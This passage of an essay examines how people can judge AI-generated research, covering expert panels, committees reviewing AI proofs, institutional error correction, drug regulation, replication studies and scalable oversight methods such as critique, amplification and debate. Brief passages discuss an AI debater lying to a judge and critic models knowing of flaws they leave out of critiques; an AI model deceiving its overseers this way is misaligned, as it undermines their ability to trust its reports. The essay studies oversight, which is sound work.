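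Experts can agree much more often when the question is narrower. Goldfarb and colleagues work at Forum AI, a company that uses expert judgments to build automated evaluators, so they have a commercial interest in its methods working. They had two experts apply written standards to AI-generated news answers and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.83 and 0.69 on source quality and 0.72 on neutrality. The "reduction compared with random" in the NeurIPS table is almost the same measure, so the conference committees would score roughly 0.31 and 0.35.

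The comparison is loose because the tasks are so different. Forum AI also revises its standards when experts keep disagreeing about them, which makes agreement more likely. This is useful if the disagreement came from vague wording, but if it came from a real difficulty in the subject, the revision could remove the part of the question that most needed an expert. Forum AI passes disputes that better wording can't resolve to a larger group of experts, who decide by majority vote if they can't agree.

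### More kinds of knowledge

Some questions cross so many fields that no expert can answer them alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use specialists who can only rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out a heart condition.

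The method works for multiple-choice questions where each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. If the specialist confirms it, the organisers know the correct answer. If the specialist rejects it, they know only that this option is wrong. They then check whether the AI chose that option.

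Suppose there are four options and the AI is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the three wrong options, and each of these is equally likely to be the one that the specialist rejected. The AI's mistake therefore comes to light a third of the time. Among the questions where a specialist rejected an option, the AI will have chosen the rejected option 10% of the time, and multiplying this by three recovers its error rate of 30%. In general, if there are K options and the AI avoids the rejected option in a share q of these questions, its estimated accuracy is

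A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here q is 0.9, so A is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7. On average the estimate is correct, even though nobody has worked out the answers to these questions.

Each partial verdict carries less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of a given number of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial ones, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many with four options and about 12.4 times as many with ten. Yin and colleagues also derive ways to combine partial verdicts with any available full answers. They tested the approach on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones. They also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

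The arithmetic depends on specialists recognising the right answer when it falls in their own field. If they wrongly reject a correct answer 10% of the time, the AI loses credit for it, and the estimate in the four-option example drops from 70% to about 64%. The method estimates accuracy across many questions but gives little evidence about any single answer. For example, a specialist who rejects one option out of four leaves two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers undetected. A hospital could use the method to decide whether an AI diagnoses well enough to consult, but a doctor couldn't rely on it to approve one patient's diagnosis.

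Research seldom comes with a list of options that divide neatly among specialists. A flaw may lie in how two parts fit together. For example, a chemist may know that an assumption is false without knowing that a statistical test relies on it. Each specialist can then truthfully report no problem in their own field even though the work as a whole is unsound. To catch such flaws, panel members need to understand enough of one another's work to ask about it. Separate verdicts help keep votes independent but make this harder.

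### Panels that have judged AI research

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians long assumed that the maximum grew only slightly faster than n, roughly as n^(1 + c/log log n). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a proof that they were wrong. Tech Jack Solutions reports that mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the proof and that a companion paper had nine authors. The exact growth rate remains unknown.

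The mathematicians both checked the proof and explained it, so other people could follow the reasoning and look for errors themselves. It was also reassuring that the reviewers included Thomas Bloom, who had documented errors in mathematical claims that OpenAI announced in October 2025. A panel that includes a critic is less likely to share the company's blind spots, though one successful review isn't enough to tell how often such a panel would accept a false proof.

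Experts have also rejected AI work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

Few judges could be better informed than people who had just worked on the same questions. They may also have been harsher than other experts, since they had already settled on their own approach. They judged only two cases and rejected both, as judges who reject everything would have done, so it is impossible to tell how well they could separate sound work from unsound. The results do suggest that AI work can succeed as engineering and still fail when specialists ask whether it answers the question.

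In October 2026, a committee of five physicists took on a much larger piece of work, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory by an OpenAI model. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had not proved that it is rigorous. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced on 26 October that the model had proved existence, and left the proof's release to the committee. Its members were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

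Reading that proof at ten minutes a page would take about 190 hours, and following it would surely take much longer. The committee had another option because OpenAI had also translated the Yang–Mills proof into Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks whether a proof written in a formal language is valid. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal theorem, but not that the theorem means what people think it means. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) stated on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the formal definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

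A week later the committee members said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the formal version has about a million lines of code. It quotes the committee as saying of the 1,147 pages, "we do not claim to fully understand". In the terms used earlier, the members recognised the proof as correct without fully understanding it.

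The committee's check was still worthwhile because it found two problems that software would miss if it checked only whether a proof is valid. In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a related mismatch between the formal and written versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Some statements seem to be easier to check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that groups from the Lean community certified both the statement and the 17-million-line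 proof a day after its release.

The committee kept the 1,147 pages private for about a month. It argued that a short delay lets a result come out together with an account of what it establishes. But a delay also prevents people outside the panel from finding errors. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* notes that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI called for immediate release. On 25 November the committee released all the remaining material it held, marking each item as unassessed. Its members still thought a delay was useful, but had decided that a group shouldn't set such a policy for itself and that physicists should discuss it openly first. The proof is now public, and the committee has begun to publish assessments of the remaining material.

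### How can a non-expert choose the experts?

The argument continued after the committee's approval. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's claim to have solved part of the prize problem is "extremely misleading". He points out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak-existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, and says that OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense. Jaffe, a member of the committee, wrote that description with Edward Witten, who calls the proof a "very important milestone", according to Mint.

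When two apparent experts disagree, most people don't know enough about the subject to judge the dispute directly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice in this position can reasonably prefer one expert to the other. Whoever appoints a panel to judge AI work faces the same problem, unless they are already an expert and so need the panel less.

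Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence. The novice can listen to the experts argue, see how many other experts agree with each side, look at qualified assessors' appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), consider the experts' interests and biases, and examine their track records.

A good debater may seem to win an argument while being wrong, which is a particular worry when an AI has written one side. Agreement from more experts is further evidence only if those experts would have noticed a mistake. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. This is the problem of correlated errors again, for someone who has no way to measure the correlation r. Several newspapers reported that the Yang–Mills proof was sound, but a reader shouldn't count those reports as separate confirmation, because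 they relied largely on one committee.

Gross won a Nobel Prize for work on the theory in question, and Jaffe helped define the problem, but OpenAI chose whom to approach. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company also formed an outside group to examine its claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard some computing problems are. That group includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis. Any bias they have is presumably against the disproof, so their approval would be stronger evidence than approval from people who had hoped for a disproof.

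The Yang–Mills committee published faults in OpenAI's submission, which is some evidence of its independence. A novice therefore has fairly good grounds to trust its judgment that the formal theorem describes Yang–Mills theory. It is less clear whether the result meets the existence part of the prize problem. Woit's objection rests on a specific passage that anyone can read, but it takes expertise to tell whether the passage applies to the proof. His criticism of the rest of the material is better supported. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he calls the assessments of OpenAI's other physics claims "highly incomplete", and the committee itself does not ask anyone to treat its release of that material as an endorsement.

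Track records are the most useful of Goldman's five sources of evidence when they exist, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction that only an expert could make. For example, few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether it happens. Nobody yet has a long record of judging thousand-page proofs written by AI, and it will take years to learn which early verdicts were right.

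## Judgment by institutions over years

A panel normally gives one verdict, based on the evidence available when it meets. An institution, such as a scientific field or a drug regulator, lasts long enough to collect more evidence after the first approval and reverse that approval if necessary.

Some of the new evidence comes from replication, when other researchers repeat an experiment to see whether the first result was a fluke. More comes from use, since a hidden side effect may only appear once many people take a drug. Rivals help too, since a scientist can build a career on showing that a famous result is wrong. Over time people also learn whose early verdicts held up, which is the evidence Goldman's novice most needs when choosing between experts. If a result turns out to be wrong, a journal can retract the paper or a regulator can take the drug off the market. By contrast, the two NeurIPS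 committees that disagreed about a paper judged it before anyone could try to build on it.

### Knowing what no member can check

Institutions can also handle work too large for any one member to check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Groups in five places analysed the pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and isolated 47 that showed the particles they were looking for.

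Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Hardwig imagines a chain of people in which each relies on what others have established, and the last draws a conclusion that nobody has all the evidence for. He says that either the last person knows the conclusion "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community knows it although no single member does, and he leaves the choice to the reader. On either description, an evaluability ceiling that required one person to check everything would exclude a good deal of ordinary physics.

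Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If that person is wrong, everyone else in the chain may be wrong too. Often no one checks, because scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and seems suspicious. William Bugg, one of the 99 authors, expected another group to have a better technique within three years and the paper to be of no general interest within five. A better measurement could expose a mistake in the first one, but once people stop reading the paper, they are unlikely to look for subtle errors in it.

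### How long an error survives

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that an error nobody has found yet has a chance h of being found each year. The chance that it survives T years is then

(1 − h)^T

| Chance of discovery each year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| h = 0.02 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

In the second worked example near the start, a weak judge accepted 665 sound works and 180 unsound ones, so 79% of the accepted work was sound. Suppose an institution keeps examining those works and withdraws each one it finds to be unsound. After five years with h at 0.2, about 59 unsound works remain and the sound share is 92%. With h at 0.02, about 163 remain and the sound share has risen only to 80%.

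The value of h depends on how many people examine the work and how likely each is to notice the error. If n people examine it in a year, and each independently has a chance d of noticing the error, then h = 1 − (1 − d)^n. With d at 1%, twenty careful readers a year give an h of about 18%, and two give about 2%. The same error could therefore have an h close to either row of the table, depending on how many people read the paper carefully.

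Using the work exposes an error only if the error makes something go visibly wrong. People will quickly find a bug that crashes a payment system every morning, but they may not find a security hole even after millions of ordinary payments, because those payments work the same with or without it.

Some errors are also much harder to find than others. If half of 100 errors have an h of 0.2 and the other half have an h of 0.02, the institution finds about 11 in the first year. After five years about 62 remain, about 45 of them hard to find, and the institution now finds only about four a year. Someone who looked only at the falling number of corrections might conclude that the work was nearly free of errors.

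### Approving drugs by their results

Drug regulation is probably the best-developed case of judging work by its outcomes without fully understanding it. People had taken aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. A regulator can likewise approve an AI-designed molecule based on what happens to people who take it.

Drugs usually go through three phases of trials before approval. Phase I typically gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. Phase II tests it on up to several hundred patients, and phase III on roughly 300 to 3,000, often over several years. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a report by the American biotechnology trade group BIO, found that 52% of drug programmes passed phase I, 29% of those that reached phase II passed it, and 58%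 of those that reached phase III passed it. Regulators then approved 91% of the applications. Together, these rates give a drug entering phase I about an 8% chance of approval. Some programmes ended for commercial reasons, but many molecules that experts had thought worth giving to people did not work.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally asked for two convincing trials before approving a drug. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, and so about a 1 in 1,600 chance in two independent ones. Requiring a second trial also makes the FDA more likely to reject a drug that works. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the drug will pass both only 64% of the time.

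When an AI designed the drug, random assignment to drug or placebo also limits the influence of a persuasive explanation of how it works. The explanation may impress a reviewer, but it does little to change the measurements if neither patients nor doctors know who got the drug. The developer can still choose a measure of success that favors the drug or hide data, so regulators also need trial plans registered in advance and access to the records.

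Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will include no cases. Once a million people have taken it, about 100 will have had liver failure, and doctors who report cases to the regulator may notice the pattern. Harms that take a long time to appear are also easy to miss. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999, and tens of millions of people had used it by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004. The withdrawal followed a long trial that found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken the drug for over 18 months.

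Patients with serious diseases may not be able to wait for long trials. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant a drug accelerated approval based on a substitute measure, such as whether tumours shrink, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) were off the market for that use, and 7 (15%) were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 uses (43%), so the FDA converted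 at least nine without this evidence. The follow-up caught some mistakes, but the FDA often accepted weaker evidence than the name "confirmatory trial" suggests.

Withdrawal can also be slow even when the evidence is clear. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. The manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the FDA didn't complete it until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which should shorten the wait for trial results.

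### How often published findings hold up

In most research, no regulator requires a second trial. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, estimated that only about 1% of the papers published in 100 leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. Replications succeeded less often when none of the original authors took part, which is a reason to value replications by rival researchers.

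Large projects have since tried to measure how many unreliable results had gone unnoticed. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the average effect was about half as large in the replications. SCORE, a newer and broader project funded by the US military research agency DARPA, repeated studies from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half held up. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative obtained usable replications of 47 biomedical experiments, and between 15% and 45% of the results held up, depending on the criterion.

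These percentages aren't the share of findings that are true, because a replication can miss a real effect by chance or differ from the original in some way that matters. Still, journals had accepted all of the psychology and social science papers in these projects, generally after expert review, so the results are hard to reconcile with a low false-acceptance rate for panels.

Scientists discovered that many published findings were shaky, but only after funders paid for projects designed to check them. Not everyone took notice of the results, and wide citation did not mean that a finding had been widely checked. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that papers that had failed to replicate were cited more than papers that had replicated, and that only 12% of the citations after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

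### A proof of more than 10,000 pages

Some mathematical proofs are as hard for one person to check as Hardwig's experiment. The standard example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. Under the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages, spread over several hundred papers by about 100 authors.

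Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. One part, about a class called the quasithin groups, rested on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript of some 800 pages. Specialists learned of the gap, but closing it required years of technical work on a theorem that most people already considered proved. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of the missing part in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

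Mathematicians used the classification constantly in those two decades, but using it did not help close the gap. The gap could be filled and the theorem held, so applying it could not have produced a contradiction that revealed the problem. Someone might have stumbled on a group missing from the list, but a gap in the proof of a true statement can be found only by reading the proof. The rules for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes include a waiting period, which also helps only if people study the proof in the meantime.

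The case is still encouraging for the institutional standard. Very few people could have judged the quasithin problem, and solving it gave them no new theorem to announce, but mathematicians in the field remembered that the work was missing and eventually did it. A committee that had approved the proof in 1983 and then disbanded could not have returned to the missing work.

### Which kinds of research correct themselves

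Institutions judge some questions better than others, and Carlsmith's three domains of research (measurable metrics, normal science and conceptual research) help explain why. He credits the good record of normal science, in which he includes mathematics, to experiments that let researchers test an idea repeatedly against new data and to formal mathematical ways of checking an argument. Fields seem to do worse where these are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to settle disputes that involve no testable predictions.

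The division depends on how people can evaluate the work, so an idea that takes great conceptual skill can still belong to normal science. Einstein's theory of relativity does, because it made predictions that others could test. The division also depends on when people need to judge the work. A forecast about 2050 will eventually prove right or wrong, but it counts as conceptual for anyone who has to act on it now. Some early proposals for overseeing advanced AI were conceptual when they appeared and became testable as AI systems improved.

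Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI do experimental alignment research and people evaluate it. Researchers can experiment on AI models much faster and much more freely than biologists can on animals. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying threats or arguing that a new system is safe. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, and this might be enough to train an AI to write good philosophy. But someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous system needs the right answer, and agreement that an argument is good doesn't show that its conclusion is right.

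The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that what matters is how easy it is to verify progress, and that the three domains are a distraction. In his account, some scientists are good at judging ideas by their plausibility and fit with what is already known, and they often work out the truth early from indirect evidence, while others don't see it. In the sciences, the first group can keep collecting more direct evidence until the second has to concede, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas persist, and the people who hold them can be promoted and hire others like themselves. Byrnes concludes that, roughly, human institutions make systematic progress only where even people without this good judgment can verify it.

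Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but thought it important to know what makes verification easy, and he put experiments and formal methods among the main causes. The two positions are therefore close. Byrnes adds that it isn't enough for a few brilliant people to be able to recognise good work, because an institution also has to identify those people and put them in charge, which is difficult without evidence that everyone else can recognise.

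The cases above only partly fit Byrnes's view. Drug trials support it, since a company can't easily argue its way past a trial in which patients on placebo did just as well. The classification of finite simple groups is a problem for the strong version, because mathematicians closed the gap even though hardly anyone could verify the work. Psychology raises a different problem, which is that easy verification only helps if someone has a reason to do it. Its experiments were often cheap and easy to repeat, but for decades people mostly didn't repeat them.

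### When there isn't time

The institutional standard is the most demanding of the unaided ones, and its main drawback is delay. Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI systems rapidly improve other AI systems while safety work waits for slow and scarce humans. Suppose developers need a piece of safety research within six months. If h is 0.2 a year, an error in that research has an 89% chance of surviving the six months. To reduce that chance to 33%, as five years would at the same h, h would have to be about 0.89 a year.

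Institutions may not always need years to judge a result. Time matters only because examining work for errors usually takes time. Experiments on AI models can run at computer speed, so a well-funded field might fit several rounds of replication into six months. But a trial that measures a drug's effect on people's lungs over 52 weeks takes at least 52 weeks, however many researchers work on it.

Irreversible harm is harder to deal with. Doctors and researchers learned what was wrong with Vioxx from patients who had heart attacks, and withdrawing the drug did nothing for those who had died. Medicine accepts some irreversible harm because the damage from one bad drug is limited and the next decision can be better. Carlsmith points out that AI researchers can usually try again after a failed training run, but might not be able to after a critical flaw in the argument that a powerful AI is safe.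 An institution can still require small-scale tests before allowing such a system to act, but it then has to judge in advance, without the evidence from outcomes that made its judgment better than a panel's.

### When there is too much to check

Even an institution with plenty of time can receive more work than it can examine. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service.

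Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but a later report credits outside experts.

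Finding an error on the first day is a good sign, but the easiest errors tend to be found first, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the rest will be found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, around 216 main results don't have a Lean version. A specialist who needed two weeks for each would take more than eight years to check them all.

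There are enough mathematicians to do eight years' work in a month, but only a few can judge any given result, and they have other work to do. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even reading the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, was "overwhelming".

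Bad writing makes each check even slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Rejecting a paper this way avoids accepting a false result, but it also loses the result if it is correct.

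In the survival model, a large increase in the number of papers can let more errors survive, even if the papers are no worse than earlier ones. In the example above, twenty careful readers a year gave an h of about 18%. If the number of papers grows tenfold while the number of readers stays the same, each paper gets two readers a year and h falls to about 2%. Most errors would then last more than five years, whereas before most would have been found by then, even though every reader is as careful as before.

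OpenAI has taken some steps that should help. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public. People who relied on an earlier version can therefore see what changed. OpenAI has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, would have preferred it to announce the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Mathematicians could then have started with work whose logic a machine had already checked, and spent their time on what the theorems mean and whether they matter.

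Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. A list of failures would help others estimate how reliable the model is on a given type of problem, and so decide which of its unverified proofs to examine first. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If many do, the manuscripts may lose some of their most critical readers.

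Mathematicians also need to be rewarded for checking. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* describes an open letter from the computer scientists examining OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The letter asks their field how researchers should give credit for checking, correcting, simplifying and explaining AI results, as well as for the discoveries themselves. A young mathematician who spends a year confirming someone else's proof usually has little to show for it when applying for a job, and the same is true when the proof comes from an AI.

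## Humans assisted by AI: how the assistance is meant to work

Institutions judge well partly because they can take years, and even a large field has too few specialists to check everything AI now produces. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. They try to replace a judgment too hard for a person with smaller ones the person can make.

| Method | What the AI does | What the person still judges |
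|---|---|---|
| Critique | Points out a possible flaw | Whether the flaw is real |
| Iterated amplification | Answers smaller questions | What to ask, and what the answers add up to |
| Recursive reward modelling | Checks or summarises parts of the work | How good the work is, given that help |
| Debate | Argues against another AI | Which side's argument fails |

### Pointing out flaws

Critique relies on the assumption that judging a flaw is easier than finding it, as Leike assumed about bugs in code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques. One of their practice tasks shows why the assumption is plausible. An AI answers that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, and the critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. A person can confirm this just by adding 5 and 9 and checking that nothing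 carries over from the column to the right.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is enough evidence for a checker to decide whether the claim is right. The critique is valid if the checker upholds it within a fixed budget. A critic can claim that the answer contains an error and offer a counterexample or a failed test as the witness. It can also claim that the question is ambiguous, or that the answer leaves out too much to be checked in the time available. This last kind of claim lets an overseer send work back without having found a mistake in it.

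A critic may also be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to explain how. Saunders and colleagues measured both abilities and found no clear sign that the gap between them narrowed as models grew. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques.

Critique gives better grounds for rejecting work than for accepting it. If a critic shows a person a real flaw, the person can reject the work without trusting the critic. If the critic finds nothing, the work may be sound, or the critic may have missed something. A person who relies entirely on the critic to find flaws, and judges every critique correctly, will still accept 20% of unsound works if the critic finds the flaw in 80% of them, and 80% if it finds the flaw in only 20%.

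### Splitting up a question

Some questions are too large for a person to answer by looking for one flaw. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Waiting to see how each design turns out would take about ten years. Instead, a person could ask AI assistants which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The assistants could split these questions further, for example by separating construction costs from maintenance costs. The person would then combine the answers, partly by deciding what risks the city should accept. The research organisation Ought calls this general approach factored cognition, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

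Iterated amplification trains an AI to imitate a person who is using that AI's help. At first the AI answers at random, so its help is useless and the person can answer only easy questions. The AI learns to imitate those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easier ones the AI can answer, and the AI learns to imitate these answers too. If all goes well, repeating this produces an AI that approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the AI has something to learn as long as a person with several copies of it does somewhat better than one copy alone.

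A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person time. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The second model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations, whereas training an AI directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up real ones.

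The finished AI also doesn't have to work through the smaller questions. It may have learned shortcuts that produce the same answers, possibly much faster. But then a person who receives its answer to a new question has no chain of smaller answers to inspect, so all the human judgment took place during training.

### Helpers that train the next AI

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people rate a new AI's work with help from AI systems they trained earlier on simpler tasks. People then use the ratings to train the new AI, which can help them rate the work of the next one. In amplification, by contrast, people usually train the AI to imitate the answers of a person with assistants.

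Rating a fantasy novel takes a long time because someone has to read it. AI helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person could rate the novel using their reports. For a research paper, a helper could check whether the experiments were done properly and the results are new. Leike and colleagues note that peer reviewers already assess research routinely, and that assessing research is often much easier than doing it. But replications often fail, so routine peer review supports the method less than it may seem to.

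The helpers also need to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a novel copies another book, training won't discourage copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI list the aspects to check and another look for omissions.

As helpers improve, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation, much as a chief executive sets a company's direction and leaves the details to others. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. If the first helper wrongly approves 2% of unsound work and that rate rises by 50% with each generation, it reaches about 15% after five more generations. If the rate halves with each generation instead, it falls to about 0.06%.

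### A thousand small judgments

Splitting up a question increases the number of judgments that can go wrong. Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 smaller judgments, each of which is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%. Christiano and colleagues saw a much milder version of this in their puzzles, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting.

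One remedy is to make each judgment several times and take a majority vote. With three independent judges, each majority is right about 99.97% of the time, and all 1,000 majorities are right 74% of the time. With five judges, all 1,000 are right 99% of the time. Using five judges takes 5,000 judgments instead of 1,000, which may be practical if AI makes most of them.

As with panels, voting doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share. If each question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misleading every judge, the chance that the majority is right on all 1,000 questions is at most 0.999^1000, or about 37%, however many judges vote. Shared mistakes are a particular worry with copies of the same AI, since they learned from the same data. Leike and colleagues mention using groups of different agents to reduce errors, but this would help only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

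The 0.004% figure also assumes that every judgment must be right for the answer to be right. A single false step can invalidate a mathematical proof, but many arguments can tolerate some errors. If someone reads 1,000 studies to find out whether most of them support a drug, misreading ten rarely changes the answer.

### Two AIs and a judge

Debate is meant to spare the person from judging all 1,000 steps by having an opponent pick out the one that matters. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system wins and the other loses. Nobody assigns them sides, so both can give the same answer.

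Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person might have changed their mind after each statement. The debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that would change the person's mind again. It leaves out other relevant considerations, such as the beaches or the weather, because each side gives only what it considers its best argument.

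The same approach could help with the payment code discussed earlier. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI writes a large code change and another claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first AI works through the function step by step. The second objects to a step that uses a software library, and the first defends it by citing the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

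For debate to work, lying must be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, but say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It depends on the human judge as well as the debaters. For instance, a judge who already believes something false may side with an AI that repeats it over an honest opponent.

### What perfect debaters could settle

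In the theory of debate, a computer program with limited time stands in for the person, and the question is which problems the program could settle with help. On its own, it can solve the problems in a class called P, where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

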